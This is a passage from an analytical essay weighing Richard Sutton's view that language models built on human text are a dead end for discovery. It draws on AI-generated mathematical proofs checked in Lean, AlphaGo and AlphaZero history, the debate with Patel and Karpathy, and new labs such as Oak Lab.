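At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the five problems outside geometry by hand. Four of these required finding an answer, such as all functions with some property, before proving it. Gemini guessed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted nearly all the wrong ones. AlphaProof then proved three of the five problems, with two to three days of extra training for each. These included the contest's hardest problem, which only five human contestants solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems. A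 separate program solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind (2024) announced this as the first silver-medal result by an AI system.

None of this tests the ceiling claim directly, because the people who set Olympiad problems already know the solutions. AlphaProof went beyond the formal proofs it started with, as Silver and Sutton wrote, but formal proofs are a tiny part of the mathematics that people know. Hubert and colleagues conceded that Olympiad problems use a fixed library of known concepts, and they expected research mathematics to be harder because it requires new ones.

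### Three results from October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, in 372 groups, many of which settled open questions. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed. A unique game is a colouring puzzle in which each rule links two points, and the colour of one determines the only acceptable colour for the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find, because you can colour one point and follow the rules from there. The conjecture concerns puzzles where some rules must be broken. It holds that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle where 99 percent of the rules can hold at once from one where at most 1 percent can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. It follows that, for many practical problems, doing even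 slightly better than the standard approximate methods is also NP-hard.

Lean has checked the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently nobody yet understood it or almost any of the other proofs in the release (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*). His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, has worked on the conjecture for as long as he has known her. She told him the paper was so badly written that she couldn't read it without help from an AI, and that many of its citations were irrelevant. She also said that the proof relies on a "completely new bizarre code", unlike either of the codes specialists would have expected.

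An expert scoring that manuscript by reading it would probably have given it a low mark, which is the limit that Silver and Sutton see in human raters. Lean, by contrast, checks only the logic. But human researchers may not have been far behind. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists heard rumours of the AI proof and rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

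The second result, which OpenAI published on 26 October, refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables in each. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. Better algorithms take 2 to the power of some fraction of n, and the hypothesis was that this fraction can't go below some fixed limit above zero. The refutation means the fraction can be as small as you like. For 1,000 variables, reducing it from a third to a hundredth cuts the number of steps from about 2³³³ to 2¹⁰, although these figures leave out overheads that may be enormous at any practical size.

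Most experts believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers assumed it. The result is especially relevant to the ceiling claim because a system that only repeated the prevailing view in its training text would have treated the hypothesis as true, much as Silver and Sutton's imagined agent of five thousand years ago would have explained nature by spirits. Aaronson also reports that the model settled a question about quantum computers that he and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and that the answer was the opposite of what most specialists expected.

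The model produced the refutation on 16 October, and a Lean version followed on the 17th, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026). OpenAI approached outside experts only after that. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis with Francis Zane, agreed to lead a group that would examine and explain the proof, together with Ryan Williams of MIT.

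The third result is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured that a wave can focus very sharply but only briefly, so that at a typical moment it is much more spread out than when it is most focused. Veja's *Entenda anúncio da OpenAI, criadora do ChatGPT* explains that proving this also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of a question about how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction. Human mathematicians had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and Kakeya in three dimensions in 2025. The model proved both in every dimension, and the key to the proof is an auxiliary equation that it constructed. The proof is dated 18 October, and the Lean version came a day later.

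Anthropic's models have produced equally important results. In November, Levent Alpöge used them to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns where certain functions connected with the prime numbers equal zero. The Lean proof is 17.4 million lines long (Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture by Leslie Valiant about the determinant and the permanent, two formulas that combine the entries of a square table of numbers. The determinant is easy to compute, but Valiant conjectured that the work needed to compute the permanent outgrows every fixed power of the table's size. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that Anthropic's lower bound on that work is slightly higher than OpenAI's.

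### Prompts, checking and undisclosed training

People did little to guide the model toward most of the 6 October results. It received about 4,000 problems, and nearly every published result came from a single agent answering a single prompt (The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*). *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the prompt told the model to resolve the problem even if it was open. One exception, a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, took more than one prompt. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, needed a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars. Less is public about the prompts behind the two results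 of 26 October.

These figures help show how much the checking contributed, which matters for Sutton's argument. The model succeeded on about 9 percent of the problems if each of the 372 groups counts as one success, or 18 percent if each manuscript does. So a checker that looked only at finished proofs would have had to reject perhaps nine in ten. Picking out one attempt in ten supplies log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits of information, and a long proof contains far more than that. Almost all the sorting of good ideas from bad must have happened earlier, in training or during the hours of reasoning.

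OpenAI has withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts, and all three lacked a Lean proof, according to thezvi. The 26 October announcement also included a proof in quantum field theory, the physics of particles and their forces. That proof has no Lean version either. A group led by the physicist David Gross is examining it, and OpenAI has left the release of the material to the group (Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*).

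OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the model, including what data it used, how much reinforcement learning it did and whether Lean supplied rewards. With the October manuscripts, it published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computation and statistics on the problems the model tried. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports OpenAI's statement that a model solved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, which suggests the company was testing it during training. An advisory panel that OpenAI set up had asked AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computation behind such results.

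OpenAI has used reinforcement learning on checkable answers since o1, so this model was very probably trained with a lot of it. Pachocki, however, credits the better base model for the breakthroughs.

### Sutton's account of discovery

In his June 2026 talk, "AI Creativity and Discovery", Sutton argued that generative AI trained by supervised learning, including every large language model, is in a precise sense incapable of real discovery, a claim he called "new and possibly controversial" (The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026)). He described discovery as having three steps (variation, evaluation and selective retention) and argued that supervised learning provides variation but no evaluation. In his view, evolution, the scientific method and reinforcement learning include all three.

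When a generative model's output is good, Sutton thinks the credit usually belongs to the texts or images it learned from. Output that goes beyond them is new, but the model can't tell whether it is any good, so a good new idea is lost as soon as it appears. He illustrated this with an old joke among researchers about a paper whose good parts aren't novel and whose novel parts aren't good. The missing evaluation can come from a person who picks the best of several generated pictures, or from a clear goal such as checkmate, a valid proof or a program that runs. AlphaProof and Claude Code meet that standard, and both are on his list of systems capable of "true discovery".

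AlphaProof's Olympiad run fits the description well. Gemini produced hundreds of possible answers, AlphaProof tested them, and the ones that survived went on to the next stage. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also fits, at least as far as outsiders can tell, since a model wrote the proof and Lean accepted it.

The Context accepts the core of the argument but objects that Sutton's examples undercut his verdict on language models. Claude Code runs on a language model that learned most of what it knows from human text. If the same network stops counting as a language model once a company adds a test suite and reinforcement learning, then these examples don't contradict the claim that language models can't discover anything, but the claim covers very few of the systems people use. Every leading laboratory now trains its models against verifiers, and even the chatbots of 2023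 were trained with RLHF.

The Decoder reads Sutton as criticising only "ordinary" generative AI, meaning models that don't evaluate their own output while they run. That distinction is also hard to apply. A reasoning model that abandons a failing approach in its second hour of work is evaluating its own output without an outside program. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is also an awkward case for Sutton. He lists it as a true discoverer, but it learned mainly by supervised learning from shapes that laboratories had measured.

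Still, the narrow claim implies that a system without a good evaluator will discover little, however much text it has read. This is a useful warning for subjects that have nothing like Lean. According to The Decoder, it is an open question how far the approach can extend beyond programming, games and other clearly testable tasks. Sutton points out that a network's variation comes mostly from its random starting weights, and that networks grow rigid as they train. He wants systems that, unlike today's, keep renewing their own structure and keep what works.

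### Imitation alone and imitation with an evaluator

The mathematical results of 2026 can't disprove the claim that imitation "in isolation" stops at human knowledge, because AlphaProof trained against Lean and OpenAI's model almost certainly trained against verifiers of some kind. Even if a base model solved some of the same 4,000 problems, Sutton could reply that Lean, not the model, evaluated the proofs.

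Refuting Sutton would require a base model that can pick out its own correct proofs. A base model might be able to do this, because human text is full of people finding mistakes, in referees' reports, corrections and arguments on mathematics forums. A network that imitates people therefore also learns something about how they evaluate. Sutton's division between generating and evaluating assumes that the ability to evaluate can't come from text, and the 2026 results don't settle whether it can.

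These results do count heavily against the stronger view that a system built on human text can't surpass human knowledge. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is the clearest case because the human text tended to support the hypothesis. Silver and Sutton feared that an agent trained on human thought would become an "echo chamber" of what people already believe unless it could test those beliefs against something outside them. In mathematics, a checker can provide that test, and the model overturned a common belief despite being built on human text. The results therefore agree with the joint paper, which allowed that the transition might have begun with language models.

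These systems have gone beyond human knowledge only in a limited sense, because people posed every problem and the models drew on human techniques. OpenAI has asked the outside groups for computer science and physics to work out whose ideas the models used and to credit them. Hubert and colleagues distinguished solving problems from building theory, which means adding new concepts to mathematics. A model that answers 4,000 set questions is mostly solving problems. The distinction is not entirely sharp, though, because other mathematicians may use the strange code in the Unique Games proof and the new equation in the local smoothing proof as tools. Neither tool shows that a model can identify which questions are worth asking.

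The new results are also hard to count as human knowledge yet. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as a kind of raw research data that specialists still have to turn into understanding. Moshkovitz expects there is a lot to learn from them, but she still suspects that the Unique Games Conjecture has a more natural proof, using a code that people already know.

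## Are language models the wrong starting point?

The mathematical results of 2026 came from systems built on human text, which Sutton thinks is the wrong foundation. Whether those results count against his view depends on what "dead end" means. The term could mean that language models will stop improving, that they can't learn on the job, or that a system that starts without human data will overtake them. People can accept one of these claims and reject another. Patel expects a learner that needs no human data to win eventually, but thinks language models may reach human-level general intelligence first.

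### Three meanings of "dead end"

Language models have so far kept improving, contrary to the claim that they will stop. The Indian Express counts Sutton among researchers who believe that the scaling laws behind earlier gains have broken down. Since then, OpenAI's base models have improved faster than in the three years before, and programming agents have changed even more visibly. In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that agents such as Claude and Codex impressed him but couldn't yet do an intern's work, and that fixing this would take about ten years. The following February he wrote, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". But programming has good verifiers, so this is weaker evidence about jobs that lack them.

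Sutton himself only asked whether language models would reach the limits of their data. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) relaxes that limit on tasks where a program can check the work.

The claim that language models can't learn on the job is accurate for today's leading products, whose weights stay fixed between releases, but it is much less certain that language models never could. *Что будет после AGI* (2026) ("What comes after AGI") reports on an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, who counts continual learning, world models and the invention of new concepts among the weak points of current models. According to Genewein, researchers disagree on whether they can fix these weaknesses by developing existing architectures or need new ones.

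In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel suggests one possible fix. A laboratory could give a model a tool for fine-tuning its own weights on text it selects, then use RL to reward the model when this helps it solve problems too long for its context window. The model would learn which text is worth training on. Patel says he is agnostic about whether this would work. Javed objects only to freezing models after release, as he told Sequoia Capital, so his objection doesn't imply that learning from human text was a mistake.

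The remaining claim is that a learner without human data will overtake language models. This is a forecast, supported mainly by the history of Go and also by some general arguments that Sutton gave Patel.

### Goals and ground truth

Sutton uses the definition of intelligence given by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token, Sutton replied that this doesn't count as a goal, because the prediction doesn't influence anything. He is right about pretraining, since the sentence about the capital of France ends in "Paris" whatever probability the network gives that word.

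In an RLVR rollout, unlike in pretraining, each token the model writes affects what it writes next and whether it earns the reward. When Patel raised the Mathematical Olympiad as an example, Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. His objection therefore applies to base models, and perhaps to reasoning models after release, when no more rewards arrive. But McCarthy defined intelligence in terms of the ability to achieve goals, so the lack of rewards after release shouldn't matter much. A coding agent that works for hours until a failing test passes has that ability, even though a user chose the goal and the agent's weights never change.

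Sutton also argued that language models can't have prior knowledge, meaning a first guess that later evidence will confirm or correct. Such a guess has to be about something that can turn out true or false. Nothing in a chatbot's situation defines a right answer to a user's question, so the chatbot never finds out whether its answer was right. Sutton therefore rejected the idea that pretraining gives a model a head start on learning from experience.

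But Sutton also told Patel that in reinforcement learning people can supply knowledge in advance, because the reward defines the right thing to do and the agent can check what people told it. RLVR meets that condition. If a base model solves one kind of problem once in a hundred attempts, a verifier can identify the successful attempts, and training can reinforce the behavior that produced them. The base model's behavior is then a first guess that can be checked, as Sutton requires. His objection still holds for tasks such as writing condolence letters and history essays, which have no verifier.

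RLVR doesn't supply everything he means by ground truth, however. He wants an agent to predict what the world will do and to change when the prediction fails. Suppose a coding agent edits a function, expects the tests to pass and gets an error message. Training normally adjusts only the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote, so it makes the bad edit less likely but doesn't teach the agent to predict the message. Patel concedes this gap in his essay. Animals learn a lot from what they observe, while a model in RLVR learns mostly from a single reward at the end. The obvious remedy is to fine-tune the model on everything it observes, but researchers have told Patel that the simplest way of doing this doesn't work well.

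Patel does not accept that language models therefore have no world model. He thinks Sutton should define the term by what a system can do, not by the process Sutton considers necessary to build one. In ordinary cases the dispute makes no practical difference. A model that predicts what people would write about a glass falling on a stone floor will also predict that the glass breaks. Predicting what people would write differs from predicting what will happen where people have written nothing or have been wrong. A system that compares its predictions with events can notice its mistakes in those cases, which a system that learned only from people has no way to do.

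### Imitation as reinforcement learning one token long

Patel's main reply is that imitation and reinforcement learning aren't opposites. He describes pretraining as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, in which the model guesses the next token and is rewarded for guessing well. A short calculation shows that this is almost literally correct.

Suppose the next token in a text is "Paris" and the network gives it a probability p of 0.05. Let the network write one token and earn a reward of 1 if it writes "Paris" and 0 if it writes anything else. The expected reward is then p. To raise it, training moves the weights along its gradient, written ∇p, which is the direction in which p rises fastest. Pretraining reduces the penalty −ln p, so it moves the weights along ∇ln p. The two are related by

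∇p = p ∇ln p

so both methods push the weights in the same direction. The average push from reinforcement learning is p times as large, which here means one twentieth. The network also has to write "Paris" by chance before it learns that this was the right word, and that takes 20 attempts on average. Pretraining simply gives it the word.

The calculation supports Patel's mathematics and helps explain why laboratories begin with imitation, because a model whose guesses are bad learns much faster that way. It doesn't answer Sutton's objection, because the reward in this one-token task still measures agreement with what a person wrote. Patel accepts this, but thinks the more useful question is whether imitation helps a model learn from ground truth later. He says it obviously does, and compares Sutton's complaint to telling someone who is pasteurising milk not to heat it because people want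 to drink it cold. He argues that nobody could have used reinforcement learning alone to train a randomly initialised network to win Olympiad gold or write whole applications.

With existing methods, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards seems to need a pretrained model, though no one has shown that starting from random weights is impossible. A network with random weights that writes a thousand tokens has essentially no chance of producing a correct proof, so it never receives a reward to learn from.

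### Squirrels, zebras and children

Sutton's most sweeping premise is that supervised learning doesn't happen in nature. Infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone giving them examples of the right movements. He told Sequoia Capital that even when a teacher tells someone that the capital of France is Paris, nobody tells that person how to move their muscles to say the word. Javed added that copying another speaker's exact movements wouldn't help, because they would make a different sound in a different mouth.

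Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how culture accumulates. A hunter in the Arctic can't work out from scratch how to make bait, find a seal and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed but called culture a small thing on top of trial and error and prediction. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

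Karpathy agrees with Sutton about supervised learning. An animal may watch a demonstration, but nobody moves its body to show it the correct action. The closest case Karpathy can think of is an adult holding a child's hand to guide the spoon. He suggests that a person studying a worked example is most like a language model being trained by reinforcement learning with the example in its context. The model reads the example, attempts a similar problem and gets a reward for the right answer.

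Karpathy disagrees that animals start from nothing. A zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it couldn't do if it had to twitch its muscles at random until something earned a reward, as an untrained agent does. Evolution has given its brain a powerful starting point, and much of what looks like learning in a young animal is the brain maturing. Laboratories can't rerun evolution, but they can train models on a huge number of documents, and Karpathy calls this pretraining "our crappy evolution". The result is a different sort of mind, an imperfect replica of human writing that he compares to a ghost. thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* also highlights the reply that animals don't learn the way Sutton proposes, because they depend on this outer loop of evolution.

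When Karpathy repeated the argument to Patel, Patel objected on Sutton's behalf that evolution supplies a method of learning and hardly any knowledge. The human genome has about three billion letters, each carrying two bits, while a brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. That leaves one bit for every 17,000 connections, so the genome can't specify most of them. Karpathy answered that pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds general abilities, such as picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt. He suspects that the facts hold models back by making them rely on what the internet contains, and he would like to remove much of that knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

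This supports part of Sutton's view, because it means that human data might be useful at first and a burden later. But we can't tell from the argument about animals whether language models will work. Sutton himself told Sequoia Capital that biology is a source of inspiration and not a constraint. Patel and Karpathy both make a comparison to planes and birds, which fly in different ways.

### Who gets stuck

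Sutton argues from history that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice because people get locked into it. In 2026 he was more conciliatory about the principle, saying that prior knowledge and learning should work together. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the lock-in has an organisational cause. He argued that a new kind of algorithm will almost certainly perform worse at first, and that a large laboratory with a product to sell can't accept a period of worse results.

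There is some support for this. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left to found Core Automation. He said that a heavily commercialised company like OpenAI no longer has room for that kind of basic research, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Like Silver, he regards continual learning as one of the last missing pieces. But this kind of lock-in is a problem with companies. It could delay a better method, but it doesn't make language models a bad foundation for one.

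In Karpathy's account, the people who started from scratch got stuck. Around 2013, researchers began to train agents by reinforcement learning on Atari games. For several years much of the field, including the newly founded OpenAI, concentrated on games, which he considers a misstep. His own project at OpenAI, part of an effort called Universe, tried to teach an agent to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Patel that it came far too early, because an agent that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward.

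For example, suppose that booking a table online takes ten clicks and each screen offers 20 places to click. An agent that clicks at random will succeed about once in 20¹⁰ attempts, or ten trillion. At a million attempts a second, it would take about four months to get one reward. An agent that understands the words on the buttons and makes the right choice nine times in ten will succeed in about one attempt in three. Companies now successfully train agents to use computers by starting with a language model.

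Sutton wouldn't propose random clicking either. He told Patel that an agent should be rewarded partly for understanding its environment better, so it could learn how web pages behave before it booked a table. Nobody has yet made this work on the open web without a pretrained model. thezvi concludes from Karpathy's account that if something is extremely hard, it may be better to wait until the groundwork exists, after which progress tends to come quickly.

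One of Sutton's favourite examples also counts against his word "always". He told Patel that AlphaGo was in a sense a scaled-up TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, which learned by playing against itself with Sutton's temporal difference method. The first version had no expert knowledge and played about as well as the best earlier programs. Tesauro then added features he had designed with human expertise for a previous program, and the new version was much stronger. For that program, at that time, combining human knowledge with self-play worked better than self-play alone.

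### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Go is the best case for Sutton's argument because DeepMind built strong programs with and without human games and played them against each other. The original AlphaGo began by imitation, training a network on about 30 million positions from strong players' online games until it could predict the human move 57 percent of the time. The network then improved by playing earlier versions of itself. During a match, AlphaGo combined this network with a search through possible continuations and a second network that estimated the chance of winning. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's greatest players, by four games to one.

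AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in Nature in October 2017, began with random weights and the rules of Go. For every move in a practice game, it ran 1,600 simulations of how play might continue. Training then made the network more likely to choose the moves that came out best in the search and better at predicting the winner. The stronger network improved the next search, and the cycle repeated. AlphaZero applied a more general version of the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go.

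| Program | Human games in training | Games of self-play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | About 30 million positions | Millions, after imitation | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes, at the start | Not published | Won 60–0 online against top professionals |
| AlphaGo Zero, three days | None | 4.9 million | Beat the version that played Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | None | 29 million | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
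| AlphaZero | None | 140 million | Won 61 percent of games against AlphaGo Zero |

In chess, AlphaZero also played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the leading conventional program. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Sutton, who plays chess, told Patel he admires how AlphaZero gives up pieces for a positional advantage and waits a long time to benefit from it.

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 score exaggerates what DeepMind gained by dropping human games, because the program also used a newer type of network and merged two networks into one. DeepMind estimated that each of these changes added about 600 Elo points, and a player with a 600-point lead should win roughly 97 percent of games. Both changes would also have helped a program that began with human games.

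AlphaGo Master is a fairer opponent, because DeepMind trained it with the same learning algorithm and the same kind of network, but started it from human play. The comparison is still imperfect, because Master also kept some hand-designed inputs from the older program. Master lost 89–11, which supports Sutton's view that a program can be better off without human knowledge. But Master had already beaten the best human players 60–0, so starting from human play hadn't kept it at a human level.

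In another experiment, DeepMind trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network only to predict human moves. The copy predicted them better than the self-taught network did and at first also played better, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. This is good evidence for the ceiling claim, since imitation alone stopped well short of what self-play achieved. It is weaker evidence about the best starting point, because DeepMind did not go on to train the copy through self-play.

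Patel thinks the history shows that human data "isn't necessarily actively detrimental" but stops helping much at a large enough scale. The result against Master suggests that human data may do slight harm, but the order of events supports Patel. A program that started from human games became superhuman first. Nineteen months later, the same group, which had learned a lot from that program, produced one that used no human games. Patel expects something similar on a larger scale. He writes that if language models reach general intelligence first, the systems they then build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

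Training a Go program from scratch has also become much cheaper. Eric Jang told Patel that KataGo, an open-source program from 2020, cut the computation needed to train a very strong player without human games by a factor of 40. He thinks a few thousand dollars of rented computing can now do what once took a DeepMind research team and millions of dollars. Part of KataGo's saving came from Go-specific features that its author designed, so it still relied partly on human knowledge.

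### What Go has that general knowledge lacks

A system learning Go through self-play has a perfect simulator, a clear reward and an opponent that improves as fast as it does. Self-play also provides a reward from the start, because even when both players move at random, one of them wins, and the winner's moves were probably slightly better on average.

Mathematics has a clear reward and something close to a perfect simulator, since Lean applies its rules exactly. But a random sequence of proof steps has no opponent to beat, so it simply fails, and a system can't learn from failures alone. This is presumably why AlphaProof learned from human code and mathematics before it practised.

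More complicated games give mixed results. AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft II, learned from nearly a million recordings of human games, and its training kept penalising it for straying too far from human play. It ranked above 99.8 percent of ranked players, and the researchers reported that human data had been critical. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions in 2019 without learning from human games, but its designers gave it partial rewards for things like collecting gold, and it needed tens of thousands of years' worth of play.

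General knowledge is even less like Go. Someone could work out the best opening in chess from the rules, but nobody could work out that Paris is the capital of France, that a contract needs a signature in one country and a stamp in another, or what the word "stamp" means. These facts depend on what people happen to have done. A learner without human data would have to discover them by dealing with people, which would be very slow, or by reading what people have written, which is human data.

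Javed told Sequoia Capital that a system learning from experience should encounter human culture as part of that experience and learn from it. That makes the difference between the two approaches much smaller than "no human data" suggests. The same encyclopedia could be pretraining text for one system and experience for another. The second system would choose what to read, check it against its other observations, and keep learning afterwards. Sutton also expects future agents to start with knowledge they didn't acquire themselves. He told Patel that once one digital agent has learned about the world, people could copy it and let the copy continue from there. He thinks this would save far more effort than learning from people.

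Breadth is also hard to achieve when learning from scratch. Patel's friend Toby Ord pointed out that DeepMind trained its game programs separately for each game and never produced one agent that played them all. Sutton replied that DeepMind hadn't set out to do this, and that an agent in one world would treat chess and Atari as different situations. But he said that no current method is good at carrying over what a system learns in one situation to another, and that researchers get such results by trying things until something works. If so, learning from scratch in a broad world needs an advance that nobody has made, whereas a pretrained language model already has much of that breadth, however it got it.

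### A quarter of intelligence

In 2025 Sutton called language "a small veneer on the surface" of intelligence. By 2026 his estimate was much higher. Sequoia Capital's introduction to the podcast reports him as saying that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. In the transcript, he instead says that fluent, capable use of language is "like 20 percent or a quarter" of intelligence. He doesn't describe a measurement, and he seems to have meant the figure as a rough way of saying that a lot of work remains.

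So the figure isn't an upper limit on systems built from language models. A model that has learned to use language well may also learn to prove theorems or repair software, abilities that are at least partly separate from fluent speech. But if the estimate is right, better language alone would not be enough.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver's Ineffable Intelligence is the best-funded attempt to do without human text. It raised $1.1 billion in Europe's largest seed round, at a valuation of about $5 billion, before it had an established product. Silver calls its goal a "superlearner" and intends to extend AlphaZero's approach from games to general knowledge, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026). In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on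 Google Cloud*).

Three of the six cofounders Kahn reported in September (Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh) worked with Silver on AlphaStar, so they know how useful human data can be. In 2025, Oh, Silver and others published a method in Nature that lets a computer discover its own reinforcement learning rule by testing candidates on many simulated agents. The rule it found did better on Atari games than human-designed rules. This is promising for a company that wants computation to replace human ingenuity, though Atari games have the same advantages as Go. Ineffable doesn't appear to have published any results yet.

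Sutton and Javed started Oak Lab in July 2026 after leaving Keen Technologies, the game developer John Carmack's company. In his announcement, quoted in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), Sutton wrote that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need thorough reworking. That criticism covers the neural networks in AlphaZero as well as those in language models. The lab wants algorithms that learn in real time without storing or replaying data, whereas most large systems go over stored examples in batches.

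钟 (2026), in *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战* ("Nearing 70, Sutton founds Oak Lab"), explains that Oak Lab's name comes from Sutton's OaK architecture, short for Options and Knowledge. An option is an action that takes time, such as crossing the washing line or flying to another city. It consists of a way of behaving and a condition for stopping. The knowledge is a learned model of where each option leads. In Sutton's design, the agent notices useful features of its world, sets itself the task of reaching each one, learns an option for doing so and plans with its models of the options.

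Options make planning manageable. If the squirrel needs 100 movements to reach the feeder and has ten possible movements at each moment, it has 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to consider. If it instead chooses among five options, such as climbing the fence or crossing the line, and plans three options in a row, it has 5³ = 125. It is difficult for an agent to find good options by itself, and Sutton and Javed both say that researchers can't yet build an agent that does this.

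They also need to solve catastrophic forgetting, which Sutton calls "totally curable". His cure gives every weight its own step size, which controls how far the weight moves in response to an error, and the network learns these step sizes as it goes. For example, suppose a program predicts that deliveries take 10 minutes, which is right for most houses, but a delivery to a house with a locked gate takes 14. The program has a general weight of 10 and a gate weight of 0, which it adds together for gated houses. If both weights move equally, they become 12 and 2, which corrects the prediction for the gated house but makes predictions for houses without gates two minutes too long. If the general weight has a tiny step size and the gate weight a large one, they might become 10.2 and 3.8, which also corrects the prediction for the gated house but hardly changes the others.

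A related problem is that networks gradually lose their ability to learn when they train for a long time. In a 2024 Nature paper, Sutton and his colleagues proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation, which keeps replacing a few little-used units in the network with fresh random ones. In their tests, a standard network learned to tell apart one pair of image categories after another. Its accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early pair to 77 percent on the two-thousandth, while networks with the remedy kept learning. Those networks were tiny compared with a modern language model, and it is not yet known whether the method works at that scale.

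Oak Lab eventually wants to build an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed admits that this is impossible with current technology, because just storing that many weights would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton reasons that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so the same agent ought to need only 2,000 watts today.

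People on both sides have money and careers at stake. Sutton led a DeepMind laboratory in Edmonton until the company closed it, and he now needs investors for a method he has advocated for decades. He said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that he had talked with his hosts that day about investing. The hosts, two Sequoia partners, also flew to London to court Silver, and their firm led his funding round (The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*). Silver has promised to give any money he makes from the company to charity, but his scientific reputation still depends on the outcome. On the other side, Karpathy worked at OpenAI in its early years, and the sponsors of Patel's interview with Sutton included Google's Gemini and Labelbox, which sells data and environments for training AI agents.

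Neither new company has reported results, but it is too early to count that against them. Javed expects the new algorithms to do worse than language models before they do better. Sutton hopes to have a much better form of continual deep learning within "the next couple years", and Javed thinks the 20-watt agent could be possible in five to ten. Sutton's date is close enough to test. If Oak Lab can show by about 2028 that a large network learns from a single stream of experience without forgetting, other researchers can find out whether the same algorithms also work on a network first trained on human text.
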